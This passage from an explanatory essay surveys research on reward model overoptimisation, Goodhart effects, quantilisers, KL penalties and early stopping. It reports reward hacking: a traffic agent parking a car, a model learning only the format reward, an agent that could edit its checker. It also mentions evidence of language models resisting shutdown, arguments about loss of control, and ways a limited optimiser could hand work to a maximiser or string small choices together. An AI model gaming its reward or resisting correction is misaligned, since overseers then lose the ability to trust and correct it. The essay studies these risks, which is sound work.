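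Measuring true value at every optimisation strength would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used most of these to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

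The gold score rose at first, as Goldilocks' law allows, and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where the starting score is 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. They chose the first formula after seeing results only up to $n=1{,}000$. It still fitted when they went up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The RL formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

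The formulas also imply that, with best-of-n, the gold score falls back to its starting level once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. With RL, this happens at about 7.4 times. A catastrophic outcome would have to score far below the starting level, which would be hard to reach with best-of-n. If the gold score peaked at $n=1{,}000$, the chatbot would have to write about 50 billion responses per question just to return to the starting level.

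RL can go further, and Gao and colleagues note that the $\beta$ term implies the gold score eventually falls without limit, but this is only an extrapolation. There are finitely many responses of any given length, so one of them has the lowest gold score, and the formula must fail before the average falls that low.

Averages can hide odd results on individual questions. When the chatbot was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the proxy's top choice from 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 responses, the proxy chose one about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and from 30,000 it chose a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would. The gold model is itself only a proxy, and Gao and colleagues say their experiment's main limitation is that it can't capture the gap between the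 labels and what people really want.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. In RL, $\alpha$ hardly changed, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so the decline began later. More data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared chatbots of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger chatbot started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to show much of a trend, and both chatbots were far weaker than current ones.

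RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Some changes to a chatbot's responses increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimise, though it is useful for tracking a single method. Penalising KL divergence made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

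Fresh feedback should help more. Suppose developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new proxy before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the RL formula gains an extra term, $\beta d\log k$, which makes the peak $k$ times as high. Gao and colleagues expect this to stop holding for large $k$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes later results in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round added less than the one before.

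### Sudden drops

A smooth curve lets a developer anticipate the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where true value dropped without warning. They wrote nine flawed targets for simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained systems of increasing ability, mostly by enlarging the network, but also by training longer or providing finer controls or better sensors. True value fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some level of ability.

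In one traffic simulation, the designers want short commutes and use the average speed of the cars as a proxy. A small network learns to merge its car onto the motorway, which slows the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size park the car on the slip road instead. The cars on the motorway no longer have to brake for it, so the average speed rises, but the people in the parked car never get to work.

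In the railway example, a strong optimiser made a rare state common. Here, the smaller networks hadn't learned the bad strategy at all, so there were no early instances to count. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing each system's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tested did little better than guessing on at least one task.

In most cases of misalignment, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, so a positive correlation is weak reassurance. Some of the flawed proxies did no harm. An agent rewarded for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible usually scored well at the real game too, because it passed more checkpoints. One of the five failures is debatable. The system protected a diabetic patient's health better than the cheaper treatment did, but it counted as misaligned because the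 true reward was the patient's expected costs.

### Why a proxy stops working

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. A *regressional* effect comes from noise. If the proxy equals true value plus an independent error, the highest-scoring response probably owes some of its score to luck. For normally distributed values and errors, the expected gain in true value is the gain in the proxy multiplied by

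$$\frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value}+\text{variance of the error}}$$

When the true value and the noise have equal variances, only half of each gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. True value still keeps rising with further optimisation, so this kind of noise can't explain a peak in true value.

Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on the *extremal* effects that Carlsmith discussed, which here come from responses unlike the training data. If longer responses were always better in the data, a reward model may learn that length is good, and a chatbot optimised hard enough will ramble. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Gao and colleagues link the $\alpha$ term in their formulas to regressional effects and the $\beta$ term to extremal ones.

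A *causal* effect can arise from a correlation within the ordinary range. For example, informative responses tend to be long, but padding a response doesn't make it informative. An *adversarial* effect requires a system that deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it.

### Light and heavy tails

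The claim that noise can't produce a peak assumes that very large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, as with stock market returns. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as with a normal distribution.

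Suppose that a response's true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its proxy score is that value plus an independent error. In the light-tailed case, the error has the same normal distribution. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is never negative and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)^3$. An optimiser keeps only the responses with the highest proxy scores, and the table gives their average true value.

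| Share of responses kept | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed proxy looks slightly better when the top 10% of responses are selected, but it loses nearly all its gains when only the top one in a million is selected. A true value near 99 is practically impossible, so a response that scores 99 almost always does so because of a huge error, and responses selected for their error are only average in true value.

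Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. In the heavy-tailed case, about one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A chatbot that gave such responses 1% of the time would raise its average proxy score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gave responses with errors above a million, once in 100,000 responses, the score would rise by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The proxy score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the chatbot stays almost identical to the original and true value doesn't improve. With the normal error, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.55.

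These chatbots are mathematically possible, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that the result would depend on the details of training, and that a cap on the reward would prevent the problem. A cap has its own drawbacks, since a trading system whose reward stops at some limit is not penalised for losses beyond it.

Their tests suggest that existing reward models are light-tailed. For two open models, most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible strings, so they may have missed a few extreme scores.

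Yet Gao and colleagues saw true value fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models aren't independent of true value. In their example, a proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but scores mediocre ones with a large, light-tailed, unbiased error. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong optimisation again produces no gain in true value.

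In both examples true value returns to its starting level, and "catastrophic" in the paper's title means only this. If errors are independent of true value, optimisation can't push true value below that level on average. Of two responses with the same error, the better one always scores higher, so an optimiser that favours high scores never favours a response for being bad. True value can fall far below its starting level only if the proxy overrates bad outcomes in particular.

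### Below the starting level

Proxies that reward the harm itself are easy to find. The parked car, for example, raises the average speed because it isn't moving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking around such cases. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does, so optimisation that only wastes effort doesn't count.

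They tested a toy gridworld and four more realistic environments: new versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, and a chatbot with a large reward model as its true reward. The true reward in the glucose simulation was now the patient's health, and the proxy put too much weight on saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Best result with a penalty |
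|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

Optimisation without a penalty ended well below the starting point every time. For the chatbot, the loss was over 12 times the best gain achieved with any penalty. How bad these results are depends on the environment. The worst the chatbot can do is write nonsense, but the simulated patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range, which could kill a real patient. These are the clearest experimental examples of the harsher claim, though the researchers took some of the environments from earlier work because hacking was known to occur in them.

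The usual penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities of individual actions. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many hours it leads to situations the base policy almost never reaches. Penalising the situations the system reaches improved on the base policy, while penalising its actions did not.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average ratio of new to old probability, minus 1. Their theorem says that for a proxy with correlation $r$,

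$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. At $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5 if the chi-squared divergence is 1, and guarantees no improvement if it is 4. This measure is much less tolerant of freak events. The chatbot that raised a one-in-a-billion response to 1% paid 0.15 nats of KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000. On the actual chatbot the difference was modest, 16.94 against 16.81. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

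### Can anyone find the peak in advance?

If true value rises before it falls, developers could stop optimising at the peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find that peak for best-of-$n$ and similar methods. They compare the problem to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Their algorithm uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the $n$ at which true value peaks. In their experiments, true value rose and then fell under optimisation against small proxies trained on noisy labels, and stopping at the calculated point avoided the fall. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was not to optimise against it at all.

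The method relies on a theorem that true value has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. The theorem's title describes reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem also allows true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

Even so, the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average value is 0.40 for a single response, rises to 0.60 at $n=3$, falls to 0.01 at $n=100$ and rises again to almost 1 at $n=100{,}000$. The result holds for best-of-n if true value has at most one turning point when plotted against the proxy's percentile. That may be common, but a developer who has seen one peak can't assume that the average won't turn again at larger $n$.

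The newest study of how hard to optimise asks what a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true values. They prove that the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$ nats is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true value and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given question. The reason for the second term is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and nobody can do better than picking the best of those. Even if every response were relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit from only 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has nothing left to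 learn from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 responses per question. The peak gold score grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The theoretical model describes how much good optimisation can do, but is of little use for judging how much harm it can do. Its independent values resemble those in the information bound of Marklund and colleagues, but it has no rare, disastrous outcome for the optimiser to find.

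Training a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for RL also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true value. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

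### Models trained to reason

Many reasoning models no longer depend on a learned reward model for their main skills. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a program can often check the answer to a reasoning task, and that this is one reason RL became central to such models from 2024. A correct checker has none of the errors that Gao and colleagues studied, but an agent that can edit the checker may still cheat.

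However, developers often add other rewards, and the model can end up optimising those instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned points for correct answers and for using the required format. The problems were too hard for it, so it learned only the format. The format reward rose to its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero. The training was wasted effort, since the model couldn't solve the problems beforehand either.

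Tasks without a checkable answer still need a judge. Some developers use judges that reason before scoring, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge harder to exploit. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) similarly criticises methods that give an agent a single score for each step. Nobody has yet published curves for these systems as careful as those of Gao and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the peak comes earlier or later in these systems.

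### From a falling score to loss of control

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the danger is much greater than a bad score. Training never produces exactly the system its objective describes, and the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Unless someone can show that these gaps are harmless, they say, we can't distinguish them from gaps that make true value fall without limit. Since nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation would cause such a fall, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

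The experiments support part of this. Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues could find the peak only because they had true scores, and Pan and colleagues found drops that no trend predicted. Developers who can't reliably judge a system's work would have neither true scores nor a trend to go by.

Maier and colleagues call an unlimited fall in true value the plausible default, but being unable to rule it out doesn't make it likely. Light-tailed, independent errors would let true value keep rising, and heavy-tailed ones would usually return it to where it began. Laidlaw and colleagues measured severe falls, but in simulations where agents had nothing to take over. Maier and colleagues' argument for loss of control also assumes that capable agents will resist correction because it lowers their scores. None of these reward-model experiments tested that assumption.

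## Choosing a good outcome instead of the best one: quantilisers

If a target is dangerous only when a system pursues it too hard, designers could build one that stops short of the best plan. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

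### The procedure

A quantiliser needs a target, a fraction $q$ and a baseline distribution over actions, for example how likely a human professional would be to take each one. It chooses as follows:

1. Rank the actions by their expected score on the target.
2. Keep the best ones, up to a total baseline probability of $q$.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

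With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser picks a random action from the top 10% of what people would do. With $q = 1$, it imitates people. As $q$ shrinks towards 0, it turns into a maximiser that considers only actions a person might conceivably take.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund uses a quantiliser to choose trading plans, with the fund's profit as the target and its own human traders as the baseline. The traders choose an ordinary plan worth £1 million 90% of the time, a good plan worth £3 million 9.9% of the time, and an excellent plan worth £10 million 0.1% of the time. Once in a billion choices, a trader would choose a scheme that makes the fund £10 billion by crashing the market, which costs everyone else £1 trillion.

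| | Chance of a crash | Average profit (£ million) | Profit minus harm to others (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 1$ (imitation) | 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| $q = 0.1$ | 1 in 100 million | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| $q = 0.001$ | 1 in a million | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| $q = 0.0001$ | 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| $q = 0.000001$ | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | −980 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 10,000 | −990,000 |

Here the best setting is around $q = 0.001$, where the quantiliser picks only excellent plans and the crash is still very unlikely. Below that, there are no better ordinary plans, so reducing $q$ further mostly raises the chance of a crash.

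### The guarantee

The actions that a quantiliser keeps have a total baseline probability of $q$. To make their probabilities add up to one, it divides each of them by $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Write $p(a)$ for the baseline probability of action $a$, $P(a)$ for the quantiliser's probability of choosing it, and $c(a)$ for the expected harm it does, which can't be negative. Then

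$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the baseline's. With $q = 0.001$, or about 10 bits of optimisation, a catastrophe that the baseline produces once in a billion choices happens at most once in a million. The same bound applies to the Outcome Pump when its user makes a mild wish. A maximiser has no such bound, because it can choose an action every time even if that action has a tiny baseline probability.

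The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor proved that if they know nothing about this, no other method offers a better trade-off between target score and guaranteed safety. If an agent chooses some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the baseline does, that action could account for all of the baseline's harm, and the agent would then exceed the limit. A safe agent must therefore keep every action within $1/q$ times its baseline probability. A quantiliser gets the highest average score under that cap by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

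The guarantee also makes random testing more useful. If a target is badly wrong about fewer than 1% of randomly chosen states, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ will end up in those states less than 10% of the time, provided that its baseline matches the testers' sampling method. In the earlier example, where the target has a spike on the worst state, the quantiliser would pick that state about 0.3% of the time, and the average true value would be about 0.95. Cross and colleagues, who proved that such targets can pass very strict tests, say their results are a reason to develop designs like quantilisers instead of relying only on training before deployment.

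### A baseline that is already dangerous

The bound is a multiple of the baseline's harm, so it gives little protection if the baseline does a lot of harm. If the fund's traders crashed the market once in a thousand choices, a quantiliser with $q = 0.001$ might crash it every time.

Designers would probably have to learn the baseline from data, which adds another risk, because the data may misrepresent what people do. One commenter on *Explained Simply*, a forum introduction to quantilisers, thought that AI agents built on language models already do roughly what the model predicts a person would do. Those models learned from text that includes a lot of fiction, where traders crash markets far more often than they do in real life, so their predictions can be skewed.

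A quantiliser can do harm on average even if its baseline does not. Suppose that half of the traders' plans prevent a recession and half cause one, with effects of equal size. These effects cancel out on average if the traders ignore them when picking plans. But if the plans that cause recessions are the more profitable half, a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ will choose only from those. The bound on harm still holds, because harm has only doubled, but there are no longer any benefits to offset that harm.

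Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this matters by splitting true value into the part the target measures and a hidden part. If there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be, but none to how bad, a quantiliser has the best guarantee. If there is a limit to how bad it can be, but none to how good, either maximising the target or imitating people has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

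Which case applies depends on the task. An AI that designs a shelf bracket probably has few hidden benefits to lose. For an AI that advises a government, the side effects of ordinary decisions could be enormous, whether good or bad, so the guarantee may offer little assurance.

### Small choices that add up

A quantiliser might make a million choices for a fund in an afternoon. At $q = 0.001$, its expected harm per choice is at most a thousand times that of the fund's traders. The fund should therefore expect up to one crash from those million choices, while its traders would have to make a billion choices to expect one.

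The risk is greater when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a system makes ten choices in a row with $q = 0.1$ each time. Any single choice becomes at most 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become 10 billion times as likely, which is about 33 bits of optimisation. The probability of a disaster that requires exactly that sequence could rise from one in 10 billion to certainty.

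In an extreme thought experiment, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute. Under a baseline based on traders' behaviour, buying and selling are equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the baseline, yet together the trades could form the code of a dangerous AI.

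Designers could avoid this by having the quantiliser choose a whole year's plan at once. The bound then covers every combination of trades within the plan. But the 10 bits are spread over the year's thousand decisions, an average of 0.01 bits each, which is hardly any optimisation.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise for sequences of decisions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of such sequences.) It assumes that the harm from one step doesn't depend on the other steps, and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in reasonable computing time. The assumption seems fine for most sequences of ordinary decisions, but by definition it excludes the case of the million trades.

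### Hard tasks

Ten bits is enough to pick one plan from about a thousand, so it is enough to find an excellent trading plan if one in a thousand is excellent. But suppose a researcher would think of a cure for some disease once in a trillion tries. A quantiliser needs about 40 bits to find that cure reliably, and at that setting the bound no longer rules out a catastrophe that the baseline produces once in a billion tries.

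One reply is to use a better baseline. If the world's leading specialists would come up with the cure once in a thousand tries, 10 bits are enough. The designers could also split the task into easier steps, though the bits then add up from step to step. Neither approach helps much with a task far beyond human ability, because the baseline then contains few good plans. MIRI acknowledged that systems which avoid extraordinary strategies give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks.

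Whether a task is safe depends on how common good plans are in the baseline relative to catastrophic ones, not just on the number of bits. If good plans are much more common, the quantiliser can find them while the chance of a catastrophic plan is still small. If they are rarer, no value of $q$ will make the quantiliser both useful and safe, at least when the catastrophic plans score as well on the target as the good ones.

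### Handing the job to a maximiser

*Satisficing* is an older idea for limiting ambition, in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough. MIRI describes the quantiliser as a formal version of it. The weakness of an ordinary satisficer is that it may build a maximiser to do the job, since that is a very good way to get a good enough result. A quantiliser will rarely do this if people in the baseline would rarely do it, however well the maximiser would score.

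That reply was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Few professionals could hand their work to a capable AI agent then, but many do today. A baseline drawn from current programmers would include plenty of delegation to AI agents, so the designers would have to remove it from the baseline or make sure those agents are safe.

An agent can also cause trouble without delegating anything. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems on power-seeking cover many agents that don't maximise, but their counting argument works best when an agent treats all possible endings alike, which a quantiliser doesn't. One example is a robot that, without optimisation, staff would switch off 97% of the time and that would otherwise wander into one of three rooms. Averaged over all rankings of these four endings, a maximiser stays on 75% of the time and a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ stays on 15% of the time. The quantiliser's baseline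 keeps its figure below the maximiser's, but 15% is still five times the 3% expected without optimisation.

A reader of *Explained Simply* suspected another loophole, in which a clever AI could fill the list with thousands of tiny variations on a dangerous plan so that a random pick would probably hit one. The answer in the comments was that the AI doesn't write the list. It picks from samples of what a trusted person or system would do, so the variations can't add up to more than the probability the baseline gives them. The reader also suggested skipping the top few per cent and choosing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles, but the reply was that bad plans are likely to turn up there too.

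### Competition

The table shows that the fund's profit goes up with every cut in $q$, while nearly all the harm from a crash falls on other people. A rival fund that runs its system at $q = 0.000001$ earns twice as much on average, but the difference comes entirely from the rare crash. If it makes one choice a year, it earns the same £10 million as the careful fund in 999 years out of 1,000.

In this example, a careful fund loses nothing in a normal year. It would lose if lower values of $q$ turned up better legitimate plans, which seems likely in most real industries. Grace argued that buyers have their own reasons to prefer weaker optimisers, because a system that pursues the wrong target will spoil their results too. This argument works when the buyer suffers from the failure, but it doesn't cover harm to outsiders. A group of quantilisers could also lose out to a single maximiser without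 such limits. Taylor's method gives a careful developer a way to limit a system, but these remaining problems are political.

### Attempts to build one

Carey ran an early test of quantilisers on three video-game tasks and deliberately gave the system a poor target in each. In Mountain Car, the player has to get a car out of a valley to a finishing line, but the target measured only how far right the car was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, but the target measured how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, a player can run up the score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey wanted a high score without this trick, but the target was the game's own score, which includes those points.

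Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed target in all three games. The car stayed on the hill on the right, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers learned from recordings of human play, copying only the recordings whose target scores were in the top fraction $q$, and did better than the maximiser in every game.

The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation, but in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse. One of those was Video Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, because the hidden part of its reward could only be negative. One likely reason is a shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper and only 380 for pinball, so at $q = 0.01$ the system had about 38 Hopper games to copy and about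 four pinball games. The theorem also describes a perfect quantiliser, and a network trained on a few examples only approximates one.

Language models make it easier to get samples. A commenter under *Explained Simply* described how one might now build a quantiliser by having a trusted model write many responses, scoring them, and accepting only those above some percentile. If the model writes 10,000 responses and the system picks one at random from the best ten, no response can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under the model alone, the same cap as with $q = 0.001$. Best-of-1,000 sampling also has this cap, and the commenter considered it almost as good.

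Others are less optimistic. A second commenter agreed that it shouldn't be hard to build a quantiliser from a language model, but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one participant called training a quantiliser an open problem. Filtering samples avoids training, but writing thousands of plans for every decision takes a lot of compute, and the amount grows in proportion to $1/q$.

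The closest work from 2025 and 2026 improves on best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested *soft best-of-n*, which picks among the $n$ responses at random but favours those with higher scores, with a "temperature" setting that controls how strongly. They had a small language model write 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At the right temperature, the soft version reached the peak in true value and avoided the fall that follows with ordinary best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that the system is uncertain about. The idea is that a reward model is roughly accurate for typical responses, so a very high score for an unfamiliar one is suspect.

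Neither method gives a better guarantee against catastrophe than the cap that best-of-n already has. Both aim to raise the average quality of answers, which is easier to measure.

### KL penalties

The KL penalty that developers use in training chatbots resembles quantilisation but is a weaker constraint, because it penalises the average departure from the original model's behaviour, while a quantiliser limits how much more likely each action can become.

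In the trading example, a KL penalty gives much weaker protection than a quantiliser. With the traders as its baseline, $k = 0.002$ and profit in millions of pounds, the Boltzmann optimiser that KL-penalised training aims for crashes the market about a third of the time. Its KL divergence from the traders is 8.8 bits. The quantiliser with $q = 0.001$ diverges by more, 10 bits, but crashes the market once in a million choices. The penalised system often chooses the crash because the profit is so large. The quantiliser uses only the ranking, so it would behave the same whether the scheme earned £10 billion or £11 million. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail at an even smaller divergence when the target has heavy-tailed errors.

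Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a further problem. The original model predicts what a trusted person would do. Because a good predictor is never completely certain, in an unfamiliar situation it has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take. An advanced agent could then take one of those actions and receive only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised predictor. They say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found signs of the problem when they trained a language model.

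Quantilisers have the same problem. Suppose real traders would crash the market once in a billion choices, but a model of them assigns a crash a probability of one in 10,000 because it can't rule one out. With $q = 0.001$, the quantiliser might then crash the market one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which rules out an action if there is a real possibility that the person would refuse to take it.

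### Stopping early

Another way to limit optimisation strength is to stop training before true value starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for when to stop, based on treating the learner as moving through a bounded region and having to turn when it reaches an edge.

The rule treats the target and true value as two directions, and the developers must know the largest possible angle $\theta$ between them. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, moving directly towards a higher target score also raises true value. Each time the learner hits an edge, its path bends further away from the target's direction. Training stops once the path has bent by more than $90° - \theta$, because true value might then be falling. For example, if $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the learner can continue until its path has bent by 60 degrees.

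In 30,400 runs on small simulated problems, true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented the fall every time. However, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops as soon as any true value within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. Developers who overestimate $\theta$ lose more reward than necessary, and underestimating it can make the result as bad as with no rule.

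Neth's "chill optimization" requires less knowledge. He advises people to optimise the best proxy they have until they notice things getting worse, then stop and look for a better one.

Neth thinks this could work well in public policy, but points out several difficulties. The damage may appear only after a delay. True value may also fall for some other reason, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping would be a mistake. With an AI system, the plan also depends on people being able to switch the system off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play. He still expects the off switch to be an easier problem than finding the ideal proxy for every situation.

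Stopping when things get worse also works only if they get worse gradually. The fund with the maximiser would see no decline before the crash, and by then it would be too late to stop. A quantiliser limits the danger beforehand, so it doesn't depend on anybody noticing in time.

### A general limit on optimisation

All these methods require developers to choose the limit. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues call for a general limit instead, because they think nobody can find the breaking point in advance.

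Mathematical results distinguish three cases according to the error, which is the difference between the target and true value. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, more optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case true value falls without limit. To find out which case applies, developers would have to know how the error behaves at extremes they have never observed. They would also have to compare the target with true value, but they use a target only because they can't write true value down.

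Maier and colleagues propose two kinds of limit. Developers could stop training early and leave a safety margin, or they could restrict the model's size so that it can't optimise beyond a certain point. They think caution is justified because losing control of AI would be irreversible. If a limit is too strict, developers can relax it later and recover most of what they missed.

That asymmetry is a good reason for some caution, but the proposal has a gap. A safety margin is a distance from the breaking point, so we can't tell whether it is wide enough without some idea of where that point is. The only margin certain to be wide enough is no optimisation at all. Any looser limit requires at least a rough estimate, and the argument was that no estimate is available.

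People can sometimes find the point in advance for narrow tasks whose results they can judge, so the claim that nobody can is also too strong. Khalaf and colleagues calculated it for chatbot responses, and the stopping rule needs only a bound on the angle. These methods are least likely to work for the very capable systems that Maier and colleagues worry about.

The limits Maier and colleagues propose could also make the target worse. They list three reasons why training never produces exactly the intended system: the network may be too small to represent it, the data are finite, and the search ends before it finds the best solution. Restricting the network's size adds to the first error, and stopping early adds to the third. They could reply that such errors matter much less under weak optimisation, but model size isn't the same as optimisation strength. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues,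 larger reward models let true value rise for longer before it fell, so capping their size would have made it peak sooner.

A general limit would also need a unit. KL divergence is a poor choice, because a limit that suits best-of-n sampling would be too strict for reinforcement learning. The fraction $q$ has a clearer meaning, since it caps how much more likely any action can become than under the baseline. But a regulator who set a minimum $q$ would also have to approve the baseline, because a developer could otherwise comply by starting from a dangerous one.

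## AI agents of 2025 and 2026 as a test of the genie picture

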